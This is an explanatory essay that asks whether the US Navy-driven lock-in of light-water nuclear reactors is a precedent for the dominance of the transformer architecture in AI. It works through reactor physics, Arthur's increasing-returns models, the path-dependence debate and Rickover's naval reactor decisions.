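# Light-water reactor lock-in as a precedent for AI architecture choice

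## Reactor types, AI architectures and the claim that connects them

A light-water reactor is a nuclear reactor that uses ordinary water both to slow neutrons and to carry away heat. About five in six operating power reactors are of this type. The US Navy chose it for submarines before anyone knew which design would suit civilian power stations. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan argued that this early lead, more than the design's merits, explains its later success. Economists call it lock-in when buyers keep choosing one technology because its lead makes every rival a worse choice for each of them.

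Artificial intelligence also has a dominant design. Almost all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, and developers train them on large clusters of specialised chips. If the nuclear industry settled too early on a reactor that was neither the best nor the safest available, AI developers could be repeating the mistake. That premise is far from certain, and assessing its several parts requires a little reactor physics and computing.

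### Fission, moderators and coolants

A nuclear power station makes steam with the heat of fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. In most reactors the nucleus that splits is uranium-235. When it absorbs a neutron, it usually breaks into two lighter nuclei and releases energy and an average of about 2.4 neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, and so on in a chain reaction.

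Physicists describe the chain reaction with the multiplication factor *k*, which is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If *k* is below 1 the reaction dies out, at exactly 1 it runs steadily, and above 1 it grows. Operators hold *k* at 1 with control rods, which absorb neutrons. The lighter nuclei are radioactive and keep giving off heat, called decay heat, after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor needs cooling even when it is off.

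Neutrons leave a fission at around 20,000 kilometres per second. A neutron that has slowed to a couple of kilometres per second is several hundred times more likely to split a uranium-235 nucleus, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material made of light atoms that slow neutrons through collisions. A good moderator slows neutrons within a short distance and absorbs few of them, but no material is best at both. Hydrogen nuclei weigh almost the same as a neutron, so a single collision can take away most of the neutron's speed, and ordinary water slows neutrons very quickly. Touran (2020), in *Nuclear Reactor Development History*, puts the distance that neutrons travel in water at one-fifth of the distance in graphite, which is why a water-moderated core can be small. But ordinary hydrogen also absorbs several hundred times more neutrons than deuterium, the heavier form of hydrogen found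 in heavy water.

The coolant is the fluid that carries heat out of the core. Some reactors use the same substance as coolant and moderator, and light-water reactors use water for both. The pressurised-water type keeps its water liquid at over 300°C under high pressure and passes the heat to a second circuit, where steam forms. The boiling-water type lets the water boil in the reactor vessel and sends the steam straight to the turbine.

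Fast reactors have no moderator. They need much richer fuel to make up for the low chance of fission, but they can turn uranium-238, the common form of uranium, into plutonium faster than they burn fuel. Engineers call this breeding.

### Why ordinary water needs enriched uranium

Uranium from the ground is only about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. That leaves a tight neutron budget, which a simple formula captures:

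*k* ≈ η × *s*

Here η is the average number of new neutrons released when the fuel absorbs one slow neutron, and *s* is the share of those neutrons that go on to be absorbed in fuel as slow neutrons. (The formula leaves out the small number of extra neutrons from fissions caused by fast neutrons.) For natural uranium η is about 1.33, so *s* has to reach about 0.75 for the reaction to sustain itself. The reactor can therefore lose at most about a quarter of its neutrons to leakage from the core, absorption in metal parts, capture by uranium-238 while the neutrons are still slowing down, and absorption in the moderator and coolant. Ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that *k* stays below 1 however the fuel rods are spaced. Heavy water and very pure graphite absorb few enough for the reaction to sustain itself.

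Enrichment, which means raising the proportion of uranium-235, increases η. At 4% uranium-235, η is about 1.9, so the reactor can lose nearly half its neutrons and still run. Ordinary water then works well as a moderator, and it is cheap and familiar to anyone who has worked with steam plants.

The order in which reactor types appeared follows from this budget. Touran explains that without enrichment, only a handful of arrangements could sustain a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's group built the first one in Chicago in 1942 from lumps of natural uranium in a lattice of graphite blocks. The wartime reactors at Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium for bombs, also used graphite, with ordinary water only as a coolant. Because the water absorbed neutrons, the reactors had to be large and the graphite exceptionally pure. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that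 had taken charge of American nuclear technology, funded four new reactors, all of which used enriched uranium, which had only just become available for such work. One of them was the prototype for a submarine engine.

So the merits of light water depended on an enrichment industry as well as the reactor itself. The United States had built that industry for weapons, and Britain, France and Canada could not match it in the early years, so they had good reason to work on graphite or heavy water. Some new designs face a similar dependence on fuel supply. Light-water fuel today normally contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expects that many of the new fuel designs under study will need more than 5%. A developer of a reactor that needs such fuel also has to find someone to make it.

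### Five families, and how many of each are running

The choice of reactor type was still wide open in the mid-1950s. Touran lists five concepts in the Atomic Energy Commission's Five-Year Plan of 1954 and seven types under development in the Soviet Union at about the same time. Most serious proposals for power stations fall into five families. The unit counts in the table come from the IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors*.

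| Family | Moderator | Coolant | Fuel | Units operating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light water | Ordinary water | The same water, pressurised or boiling | Uranium enriched to about 3–5% | 350 |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Usually heavy water | Usually natural uranium | 46 |
| Gas-graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide or helium | Natural uranium in early plants, enriched in later ones | 9 |
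| Sodium-cooled fast | None | Liquid sodium | Plutonium, or uranium enriched far beyond 5% | 2 |
| Molten salt | Graphite in the classic designs, none in fast versions | The salt itself | Uranium, plutonium or thorium-based fuel, normally dissolved in the salt | 0 |

Ten other reactors use ordinary water as a coolant and graphite as a moderator. All ten are Soviet designs, and seven are the same type as the Chernobyl reactors. They do not count as light-water reactors because the graphite slows the neutrons.

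The 350 light-water units consist of 307 pressurised-water and 43 boiling-water reactors. They make up 84% of all 417 reactors and, because they tend to be large, 90% of the generating capacity. *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (Hunt, 2026) reports the agency's newer total of 413 reactors, with a capacity of 377.1 gigawatts, at the end of 2025, but doesn't split it by type. *Global highlights for 2025* (World Nuclear Association, 2026) counts three reactors that joined the grid that year and seven that shut down, which accounts for the drop from 417. Whatever types those ten were, light water's share must still be between 83 and 86%.

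The industry's own count, in the World Nuclear Association's *Review of nuclear energy*, gives almost the same answer, although it includes reactors that are licensed but idle, most of them in Japan. By this count there were 438 reactors in October 2025, of which more than 70% were pressurised-water reactors and 14% were boiling-water reactors. The boiling-water share is higher than in the IAEA's operating list because 17 of the 23 idle units are of that type.

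Pressurised-water reactors are also becoming more dominant among light-water reactors. According to the World Nuclear Association, they became the leading type in the 1970s and their number has kept growing, while the numbers of boiling-water and heavy-water reactors have recently declined. The IAEA recorded five reactors joining the grid in 2024, four of which were pressurised-water reactors.

John Lindberg, who studies nuclear communication, writes in Nuclear Engineering International that no design dominated the first decade of civilian nuclear power, and that gas-cooled reactors then looked like the probable winners. The case interests economists because light-water reactors came from behind to take five-sixths of the market. This doesn't prove lock-in, because a design that was simply better would have done the same.

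### Neural networks, transformers and the machines that train them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It works in layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of parameters, applies a simple further operation and passes the result on. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces it. The AI architecture specifies which operations the network performs, in what order and on what inputs. Two networks with the same architecture can behave quite differently if their parameters differ.

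Researchers at Google introduced the transformer architecture in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a step called attention, which earlier translation networks also used, it scores how relevant the other available tokens are to each token, then blends in information from them in proportion to their scores. Nearly all of this computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Transformers therefore run well on accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are chips built to do many multiplications at once.

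Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard transformer, engineers estimate it at about six operations per parameter per token of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One accelerator chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 190 years, so developers spread the work over many thousands of chips.

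The reactor comparison can refer to the transformer, which is the closest counterpart to a reactor type, or to the whole approach of training huge neural networks on vast amounts of text with clusters of accelerators. Either could be locked in without the other. If a new architecture that ran on the same chips replaced the transformer, the rest of the industry would stay much as it was.

### The argument in five premises

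Research on path dependence in AI (path dependence meaning that the outcome depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on the merits of the options) has mostly gone on separately from the research on reactors. An argument that runs from one to the other needs five premises:

1. **Adoption brought increasing returns.** Each light-water plant made the next one more attractive than a rival type.
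2. **The early lead came from a sponsor with other needs.** The US Navy was looking for a submarine engine, and a civilian buyer would have looked for something else.
3. **The winner was inferior or less safe.** At least one rival would have served better, given the same investment.
4. **Leaving became very costly.** By the time the drawbacks were plain, no single buyer or government could switch at a bearable price.
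5. **AI shares these features.** The same four things hold, or soon will, for transformers or for the wider way of building AI.

Lindberg's article in Nuclear Engineering International summarises the reactor half of the comparison, but its argument about learning needs more support. It lists four sources of increasing returns, which are high set-up costs that push firms towards a single technology, learning from experience, the benefit of using what others use, and the fear of choosing a technology that loses out. As an example of learning, it says that operating experience has raised output across different reactor families. But if every family improves with practice, learning favours light water only because light water has had the most practice, and something else has to explain how it got ahead.

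Lindberg traces the dominance of light water to naval propulsion and energy politics. But he notes that the early gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors also owed their start to the military, because operators could refuel them while they ran, which suited the production of plutonium for weapons. Since every leading contender had military backing, a military origin can't count against light water in particular. The premise holds only if the Navy valued qualities that matter in a submarine and much less in a power station.

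Much of the argument's relevance to safety depends on the claim that the light-water reactor was inferior. Lindberg gives two reasons for this claim, wasteful use of fuel and poor handling of waste. He notes that about 96% of the content of spent fuel is currently treated as waste, although other reactor types could draw energy from it. That is a drawback, but utilities care more about the price of electricity and how often the plant breaks down, and the public cares more about accidents. A reactor can use fuel poorly and still do well on all of these. The claims that a design is inferior and that it is less safe also need separate evidence, since the cheaper design may be the more dangerous one.

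Lindberg argues that regulation makes it hard to move away from light-water reactors. Safety rules were developed around them, and detailed, prescriptive rules like the American ones are hard to apply to other types. He also predicts that a loss of confidence in light-water reactors would probably end nuclear construction altogether rather than send buyers to another type. This complicates the usual picture of lock-in, because the alternative to the dominant design may be a gas turbine or a wind farm instead of another reactor.

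The step to AI is the least secure because it consists of four claims about a young technology, and the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers can already observe whether developers benefit from using the same chips and software as everyone else, but they can't yet observe how an untried architecture would perform after as many years of work and as much money as transformers have had. Engineers have at least built and run several families of reactors, and there are records of what those reactors cost and how they failed.

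## What lock-in means and when it does harm

The claim that light water won through an early lead rests on economic theory from the 1980s. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that if technologies improve as more people adopt them, a market can settle on one that isn't the best, and that nobody could have predicted which one from costs and demand alone. He had already derived the result in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983).

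### A market with two technologies

Arthur imagines a long line of buyers, each with an old machine that will soon wear out. When it does, the buyer has to take technology A or technology B and keep it. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to attract custom. Half the buyers, the R type, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S type, prefer B. Both types also get more from a technology the more people have already bought it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. If *m* people have bought A so far and *n* have bought B, the payoffs are:

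| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R type | *a* + *rm* | *b* + *rn* |
| S type | *c* + *sm* | *d* + *sn* |

The natural preferences mean that *a* is larger than *b*, and *d* larger than *c*. Each past adoption adds *r* to the payoff for an R buyer and *s* for an S buyer. An S buyer will therefore give up B and take A when

*c* + *sm* > *d* + *sn*

which rearranges to

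*m* − *n* > (*d* − *c*) / *s*

R and S buyers each abandon the technology they prefer once its rival's lead exceeds their preference gap divided by their gain per adoption. Once A's lead passes the S buyers' threshold, the market has locked in, because both types buy A, every purchase widens the lead, and no later buyer has a reason to choose B.

The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical version in *Path Dependence*. Each buyer starts with a payoff of 10 from the preferred technology and 8 from the other, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. The initial gap is 2 and each adoption adds 0.1, so the critical lead is 2 / 0.1 = 20 adoptions. If 45 people have bought A and 20 have bought B, an S buyer, who prefers B, still chooses A because it gives a payoff of 12.5, compared with 12 from B. At a lead of exactly 20 the payoffs are equal, and for simplicity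 we can assume that the buyer then chooses the leader, so a lead of 20 is enough.

### What a head start is worth

Until A or B leads by 20, R buyers take A and S buyers take B, so each buyer moves A's lead up or down by one. Arthur treats the order of buyers as random because it depends on small events that no observer could know about. This makes the lead a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets one coin at a time on a fair toss.

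Let *P*(*L*) be the probability that A eventually takes the market when its lead is *L*. The next buyer is equally likely to move the lead to *L* + 1 or *L* − 1, so

*P*(*L*) = ½ *P*(*L* + 1) + ½ *P*(*L* − 1)

Each value is the average of its two neighbours, so *P* must rise in equal steps. It is 0 at a lead of −20, where B has won, and 1 at a lead of 20, where A has won. That gives

*P*(*L*) = (*L* + 20) / 40

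If neither technology has a head start, A wins half the time. A head start of 10 raises its chance to 30/40, or 75%, and with a head start of 20, A has already won before the first buyer arrives. The head start can come from outside the market, such as from a navy's reactor programme or, in AI, from the chips that happen to be available (Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery").

Customer loyalty can help a technology as much as a head start. Suppose R buyers' preference for A is three times as strong, with a gap of 6 instead of 2. B then needs a lead of 60 to win them over, while A still needs a lead of only 20 to win over the S buyers. From a level start, A's chance of winning is therefore 60/80, again 75%.

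In the same random walk, with a critical lead of 20, one side needs an average of 20 × 20 = 400 purchases to win from a level start, which is close to the number of power reactors now operating worldwide. With a critical lead of 5, it needs only 25. Small accidents in the order of purchases can therefore explain the choice of a reactor type only if learning is strong compared with buyers' preferences. If one type has a large head start, the outcome depends much less on chance.

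### When a lead doesn't last, and when it can't be undone

Lock-in also requires increasing returns to continue for long enough. In the numerical example, if they stop once a technology has had 15 buyers, experience can never give the leader an advantage of more than 1.5. That is less than the preference gap of 2, so both technologies survive. Arthur notes that the two can share the market when learning runs out like this. If popularity instead makes a technology worse, for example by driving up the price of its inputs, buyers shift towards whichever one is behind, and each keeps about half the market.

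Arthur's 1983 paper applies this to electricity. It suggests that most ways of generating power depend heavily on scarce inputs and eventually become less attractive as they spread (good dam sites run out, for example), so they should share the market fairly predictably. This comparison is between nuclear power and coal or hydroelectricity, and reactor types could still lock each other out. But that claim needs evidence that building one reactor makes the next of its type cheaper or better, and the measured record is disputed.

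After lock-in, the subsidy needed to reverse it keeps growing. When A's lead has just reached 20, a tiny subsidy to B would bring the S buyers back. At a lead of 120, A is worth 10 more than B even to an S buyer, so the subsidy would have to exceed 10 per purchase. Arthur concludes that governments will find it hard to keep both technologies alive, because small subsidies to the loser achieve nothing and large ones can drive out the winner. In *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) report a similar pattern in simulations. Even very large changes in the strength of the network effects usually left the locked-in technology in place, and when the modellers did force a change, the market tended to lock in to the other technology. They argue that escape usually takes a third influence besides the market and the technology, such as political decisions.

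### Where the harm comes from

In the model with two types of buyer, lock-in suits one type and disappoints the other, and neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur used a different example to show that everyone can lose. All the buyers are alike, but the two technologies improve at different speeds:

| Earlier buyers of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
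| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

The first buyer takes A because it pays 10 and B pays 4. B's payoff stays at 4 while A's begins to rise, so every later buyer takes A too. If the payoffs stay constant within each block of ten buyers, a hundred buyers of A collect 1,450 in total, whereas a hundred buyers of B would have collected 1,750.

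The first 30 buyers of B would receive 120 less in total than the first 30 buyers of A, and B would not make up the shortfall until the seventieth purchase. Whether lock-in to A does harm therefore depends on the size of the market. A is the right choice for 50 buyers but the wrong one for 100. Anyone who claims that a rejected reactor would have been better after equal development should also say how many plants that would have taken and who would have paid for the early ones.

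### Bad luck under a single planner

In Arthur's model, each buyer acts in their own interest. A single planner acting for all of them might accept early losses to reach the better technology. *Tortoises and Hares* (Cowan 1991) tests this idea with a model in which a central authority makes every choice and nobody knows at the outset how good each technology is.

The authority faces a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler can play several slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull may pay out, and the gambler learns something from it about that machine but not the others. The gambler has to decide how much money to risk on finding out the odds.

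A small example shows how a sensible decision-maker can go wrong. A government plans to build ten power plants, one after another. Its established design is worth 10 per plant. A new design is worth 16 when a plant runs well and nothing when it runs badly. The government thinks the new design is equally likely to be good or poor. Three in four plants run well if the design is good and one in four if it is poor, so the average value per plant is 12 for a good design and 4 for a poor one.

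The first plant of the new design has an expected value of 8, less than the established design's 10, but it is still worth building because nine more plants can benefit if the design is good. Suppose this first plant runs badly. By Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability on new evidence), the chance that the design is good falls from one half to one quarter, and the expected value of another attempt falls to 6. Working backwards from the tenth plant shows that a second attempt is no longer worthwhile. The government returns to the established design. Because it builds no more plants of the new type, it gets no further evidence that could change its mind.

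If the new design is good, its first plant has a one in four chance of running badly. When that happens, the government permanently drops the better option without having made a mistake.

Cowan's model adds increasing returns, since each use of a technology also improves it. He finds that central control raises the expected value of the whole series of choices, but that one technology still comes to dominate, and it may not be the best. *Backing the Wrong Horse*, the thesis in which he developed the model, explains that with this learning through use, there comes a time after which the central authority knows it will use only one technology. Without learning, the authority can never be sure that it won't return to an option it has dropped, because its current favourite may also disappoint. Simulations in the thesis supported the conjectures that stronger learning brings lock-in sooner on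 average and makes lock-in to an inferior technology more likely.

Coordination therefore solves only part of the problem. It can stop buyers from ignoring how their experience benefits others, but it can't make a few early trials more informative. This limit matters for nuclear power because governments ran much of the early work and each trial means building a whole power station.

### Path dependence, sunk costs and plain superiority

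Path dependence, where the order of earlier events affects the outcome, often goes with lock-in, but either can occur alone. In Arthur's table with one type of buyer, the market locks in to A whatever order the buyers come in, so this is lock-in without path dependence. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000), the economic historian Paul David describes lock-in as entry into a region that a system can't leave without an outside shock. He adds that the system may have locked in to the best outcome, to one as good as any other, or to one that everybody regrets.

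Sunk costs explain why people keep old equipment. A company that has already paid for a power station will keep running it as long as fuel, staff and repairs cost less than a replacement. This is rational, unlike the sunk-cost fallacy, which is to count the money already spent as a reason to continue. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, because it ends when the equipment wears out. Railway gauge has outlasted the equipment. None of the original equipment from the early nineteenth century is still in use, yet new track over most of the world keeps to the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches that George Stephenson took from horse-drawn coal wagons, because new trains have to fit old track and new track has to fit old trains. For reactors, the evidence of lock-in is therefore mainly what utilities order when they build new plants, since sunk costs can explain why old light-water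 plants stay open.

Skill is a harder case because past spending on training is sunk, but the productivity a user would lose by switching is a real future cost. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, model a single user who becomes more productive with practice and loses some of that expertise when switching technologies. The bigger the technological leap, the more expertise the user loses. Such a user may rationally refuse a better technology even if nobody else uses the old one.

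To show that a technology dominates because of lock-in, one has to rule out that it was simply better. Arthur had used video recorders to illustrate how early gains can tip a market, possibly towards the worse product. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, re-examines that case. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Machines using the rival VHS format arrived in 1977 with twice the recording time and were outselling Betamax within months. VHS went on to dominate because customers wanted the longer recording time. In Arthur's model, this means that the advantage of longer recording was greater than Betamax's lead multiplied by the gain per adoption.

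David's best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, has also been disputed. David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout, which shut out the better Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments favouring Dvorak were dubious, and the ergonomic studies they cited put its advantage at no more than 2 to 6%. The economist Neil Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, concludes that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems their users faced. David could still be right about how QWERTY spread, but the harm looks much smaller than he suggested. Light-water reactors could likewise owe their position to history without being much worse than their rivals.

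### Was the mistake avoidable?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis also object more generally that economists use one term for three different situations. In what they call first-degree path dependence, early events matter but do no harm, as when two formats are equally good and one happens to win. In second-degree path dependence, people later discover that another path would have been better, but they couldn't have known it when they chose. In third-degree path dependence, the outcome is inferior and somebody had, or now has, a feasible way to reach the better one at a cost below the benefit. Liebowitz and Margolis count only this avoidable kind as inefficient, and they think it is rare.

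Their reason is that a known and avoidable loss is also an opportunity for profit. In the table where B overtakes A, someone who owned B could sell the first units below cost and recover the money from later buyers. B's owner could outbid A's owner for those early customers because B would eventually create more value to share. An avoidable mistake can last only if someone knows that B is better but fails to make money from that knowledge.

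This objection is strong where technologies have owners, and companies did own and sell reactor designs. Arthur assumes in his model that technologies have no owners. Even where they do, ownership helps only if the owner can afford years of losses and then keep enough of the later gains. Liebowitz and Margolis's other remedy, foresight, is less dependable. They point out that if payoffs depend on the final number of users and everyone knows the payoff table, everyone choosing B is a stable outcome. But everyone choosing A is equally stable, since a single buyer who chose B while 99 others chose A would get 4 instead of 19. Arthur had already found in his 1989 paper that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

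David replies that the three degrees classify results by their efficiency, while path dependence is a property of the process that leads to them. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* he had argued that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. He also thinks the third degree is close to incoherent. If everyone knew they would gain by leaving, even after paying all the costs of organising the move, rational people would already have left. Liebowitz and Margolis report that they can't find any cases of the serious kind of lock-in, but they have in effect defined it so that it can hardly occur.

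Liebowitz and Margolis consider it efficient to keep an existing technology if switching would now cost more than it is worth. David objects that people might have avoided the switching costs altogether by choosing differently at the start, and this is his most useful point for the reactor case. He adds that societies spend a great deal on fixing the problems caused by earlier choices and count the fixes as progress. Safety equipment added to a reactor would be an example if another type of reactor had not needed it. David also notes that a government may be able to organise a switch that private buyers can't, so it may be possible to correct a mistake even when no company could do so profitably.

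The two sides disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Puffert accepts that the cases cited by believers in path dependence usually involve imperfect foresight, which puts most of them in the second degree. He and David still consider these cases important. One can reasonably agree with them about that and with Liebowitz and Margolis about blame. A choice that nobody could have known was wrong can still do harm, so it is sensible to find out more before committing. Cowan's planner does this only up to a point.

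*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) cites the view that light water is inferior to other reactor types. If it is, its dominance fits the second or third degree, depending on what the people who chose reactors could have known at the time. Whether it is inferior depends on how a rival would have performed with the same development. Liebowitz and Margolis warn that nobody can prove or disprove such claims. Their example is the electric car, which might now be better than the petrol car if engineers had worked on batteries since 1900. The warning applies less to reactors, because several of the rival types have operating records.

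## How the US Navy gave light water a head start

The US Navy had a pressurised-water reactor running in Idaho in 1953, before any American utility had agreed to buy a nuclear plant. In Arthur's model, an outside push like this can determine which technology wins before the market opens. The Navy's early reactor supports the lock-in explanation only if the Navy chose water for reasons that utilities didn't share, and if that choice then shaped what utilities could buy.

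### What a submarine needs from a reactor

Submarines of the Second World War were close to being surface ships that could dive. Their diesel engines needed air, so they ran on batteries underwater and soon had to surface, or raise a breathing tube, to recharge. American submarine officers expected enemies to become good at spotting the tube. *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), the Atomic Energy Commission's official history of the naval reactor programme, says that in January 1947 these officers asked for a "true submarine" that could stay underwater at high speed indefinitely. A reactor could power one because fission uses no oxygen.

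The reactor and its radiation shield had to fit inside a narrow hull. Neutrons travel about five times as far in graphite as in water, so if a core's dimensions scaled with that distance, a graphite core would have 125 times the volume and 25 times the surface to shield. Real designs don't scale this exactly, but a graphite core would still be larger and need more shielding, which is among the heaviest parts of a naval plant.

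The crew also had to be able to repair the machinery at sea. Neutrons turn a little of the oxygen in cooling water into radioactive nitrogen, which has a half-life of seven seconds, so this source of radiation disappears within minutes of shutdown. Neutrons also turn sodium, the main rival coolant, into a radioactive form with a half-life of 15 hours. Its radiation falls by a factor of about 2,000 in a week, but a submarine may not be able to wait that long for repairs. Sodium also reacts violently with water and freezes below 98°C.

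Sodium does carry heat well, and it stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, so it can make hotter steam, which lets a turbine turn more of the heat into work. Light-water power stations turn about a third of their heat into electricity, while plants with hotter coolants can reach about 40%. A navy can easily accept the lower figure because it isn't selling electricity. A utility has less need for a small core and more reason to care about fuel, but its needs still overlap a good deal with the Navy's because it wants reliability and easy repairs just as much.

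### Rickover's change of mind

In June 1946 the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Rickover was an engineer who had run the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships during the war. Admiral Earle Mills had picked him over another officer's candidate, but didn't put him in charge of the small naval group there. Rickover gained power over the other officers anyway by persuading his Army superiors to let him write the reports on which their promotions depended.

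He initially favoured liquid metal over water as a coolant. Early in 1947 he proposed a liquid-metal-cooled reactor, to go first into a small destroyer and then into a submarine. Liquid metal was the popular choice at the time. The Naval Research Laboratory had suggested it for a submarine in 1946, the Bureau of Ships was paying for research on it, and General Electric was studying it for a destroyer.

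In 1946 Alvin Weinberg, a physicist at Oak Ridge, had the idea of using pressurised water as both moderator and coolant. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Rickover compared many designs over the following year and came to think Weinberg's was promising. In autumn 1947 he told a group of Oak Ridge engineers that the gas-cooled power reactor they were working on had no future, and suggested they try water instead. Their leader, Harold Etherington, agreed, and they began work quietly, before the Atomic Energy Commission had approved a submarine project.

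The Navy's reactor designers needed to encase the fuel in a metal that would resist hot water without absorbing many neutrons. Zirconium resisted corrosion but seemed to absorb too many. Late in 1947 the Oak Ridge physicist Herbert Pomerance found that most of the absorption came from hafnium, an impurity that was hard to remove. Zirconium was then available only in laboratory quantities at enormous prices, and nobody knew whether it would keep its useful qualities once the hafnium was gone. Rickover committed to it anyway. Zirconium alloys now enclose the fuel in almost all light-water reactors, so civilian builders benefited greatly from a material that the naval programme had turned into an industrial product.

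Only part of the Navy backed nuclear submarines at this stage. Many senior officers cared more about getting nuclear weapons onto aircraft carriers. In the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), a submariner who worked in the Navy's headquarters in 1947 recalls his superiors warning him that too much interest in Rickover would harm his career. The Commission was no keener. In July 1947 it agreed to spend at most $30,000 that year on General Electric's reactor study, on a condition that left two engineers working on it. That December, Admiral Chester Nimitz, the head of the Navy, called for a nuclear submarine in a memorandum drafted by Rickover and a colleague. They also drafted the Navy Secretary's letters in support.

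A few stubborn people therefore had a large effect on the timing of the choice. If Mills had sent someone more patient, the Commission would probably have studied reactors for longer. This is the sort of small event Arthur had in mind, but a later choice might still have been the same.

### A decision before the studies were finished

The Commission moved its reactor work to Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, where Walter Zinn was director, and Etherington's group moved too. In December 1948 Etherington proposed drawing up rough designs for the main options, pressurised water, gas and liquid metal, so that Argonne could choose one for intensive work. He expected to finish these studies in September 1949. Meanwhile, on 10 December 1948, the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse signed a contract to build Mark I, a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor.

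Rickover worried that without a fixed design both organisations would drift into years of research. Early in 1949 he asked Argonne which approach would be best if it had to choose at once. Zinn replied on 21 March that water was best on existing knowledge. Hewlett and Duncan say Rickover could have expected no other answer. Etherington already leaned towards water and had studied it in more detail than anyone had studied any other submarine reactor, but he didn't want to commit without further work. The historians consider the decision irreversible in practice, because only Westinghouse and General Electric could have met Rickover's schedule, and General Electric wasn't yet willing to try.

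Asking which design is best on existing knowledge favours the one that people have already studied most, so a small lead in attention can grow even without a market. A utility planning for several decades would instead want to know which design would be best after equal work on each. But the first question was the right one for someone trying to get a submarine to sea quickly, and the country's leading reactor expert answered it.

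Rickover had another reason to prefer water in 1948, when uranium-235 was very scarce. General Electric wanted to build a reactor that used faster neutrons than Mark I, and the fuel for one or two such reactors might have supplied as many as six that used slow neutrons. This reason became much weaker in the 1950s as the United States built more enrichment plants and the shortage eased, but by then the water-cooled submarine was well under way.

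In October 1949, shortly after President Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test, Zinn agreed that the submarine reactor should come first among the Commission's reactor projects, but he was still not enthusiastic. He thought it would use nuclear fuel inefficiently, and said he would not have ranked it so high without the Commission's emphasis on military uses.

### Nautilus and Seawolf

The Navy kept pursuing sodium after 1949. Touran describes two parallel programmes, Project Wizard for pressurised water and Project Genie for sodium. In 1950 General Electric shelved a civilian breeder reactor and agreed to build a sodium-cooled submarine prototype at West Milton in New York State. General Electric started more than a year behind Westinghouse, and about half the technical staff at its laboratory were to work on the Commission's plutonium plant instead. The comparison was not perfectly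 even, but it was serious, since each coolant had a prototype and a submarine.

Westinghouse built the Mark I prototype reactor in the Idaho desert while a Connecticut shipyard built the submarine Nautilus around a near copy of it. The prototype first sustained a chain reaction on 30 March 1953, produced useful power at the end of May and reached full power in June. Sources give different start dates for Nautilus, mostly because they refer to different events. The U.S. Naval Institute (1960) dates its launch to early 1954. The Navy commissioned it that September, and it left for its first sea trials on 17 January 1955, the date Hewlett and Duncan give.

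Seawolf, the sodium-cooled submarine, had more trouble. During tests in 1956, leaks appeared in the steam plant, and engineers had to bypass part of it, which reduced the submarine's power. Late that year, before Seawolf had joined the fleet, Rickover decided to replace its reactor with a water-cooled one. He complained that sodium plants were expensive and complicated, that small faults shut them down for a long time, and that repairs were slow. Seawolf still served for nearly two years with its original reactor and stayed underwater for 60 days in 1958. The Navy then replaced the sodium plant with a pressurised-water reactor, and the submarine returned to service in 1960.

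The Navy's choice is better evidence for light water than an early lead alone would be, because the Navy paid to develop the main rival and dropped it after trying both. But the evidence comes from only one vessel of each kind. Some of the rival's faults also matter less on land, where a plant has more room, isn't surrounded by seawater and can wait a week for its coolant to become safe to approach.

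Seawolf's failure also led General Electric's naval laboratory to turn to water-cooled reactors. The laboratory then designed the pressurised-water reactors for Triton, a very large submarine that the Navy launched in 1958. For power stations, the company took up the boiling-water reactor, which owed less to the Navy. Samuel Untermyer, the Oak Ridge engineer who had suggested zirconium for the submarine, argued that boiling need not make a reactor unstable. Steam is much less dense than liquid water and slows fewer neutrons, so bubbles in the core tend to damp the reaction. Argonne tested this in Idaho from 1953 with small reactors that it deliberately allowed to boil, and Untermyer later joined General Electric.

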